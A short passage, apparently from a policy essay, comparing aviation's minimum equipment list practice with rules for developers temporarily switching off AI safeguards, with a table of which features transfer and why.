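*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's requirements for structure and evidence can apply to the documents that govern AI, but not to AI systems themselves. A document stays the same once written, while a model's behaviour is much harder to specify. Similarly, some features of an MEL carry over to AI and others do not.

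| Feature | Usable without failure rates? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Naming each safeguard that may be off | Yes | The developer only needs to know what safeguards it has |
| Deadline | Yes, to force a review | It prevents a forgotten exception but does not make the period safe |
| Record of reasons, dates and approver | Yes | It lets others find repeated or expired exceptions |
| Notice to an outside body | Yes | The body can ask questions even if it cannot calculate the risk |
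| Provisos | Only if somebody can test them | Staff can confirm isolation, but not a model's good intentions |
| Interval calculated from risk | No | The calculation needs a target and the probability of harm |
| Credit for the remaining safeguards | Only as far as joint tests support it | Their failures may coincide |
| Standard intervals for every developer | No | The same ten days could be harmless for one model and dangerous for another |
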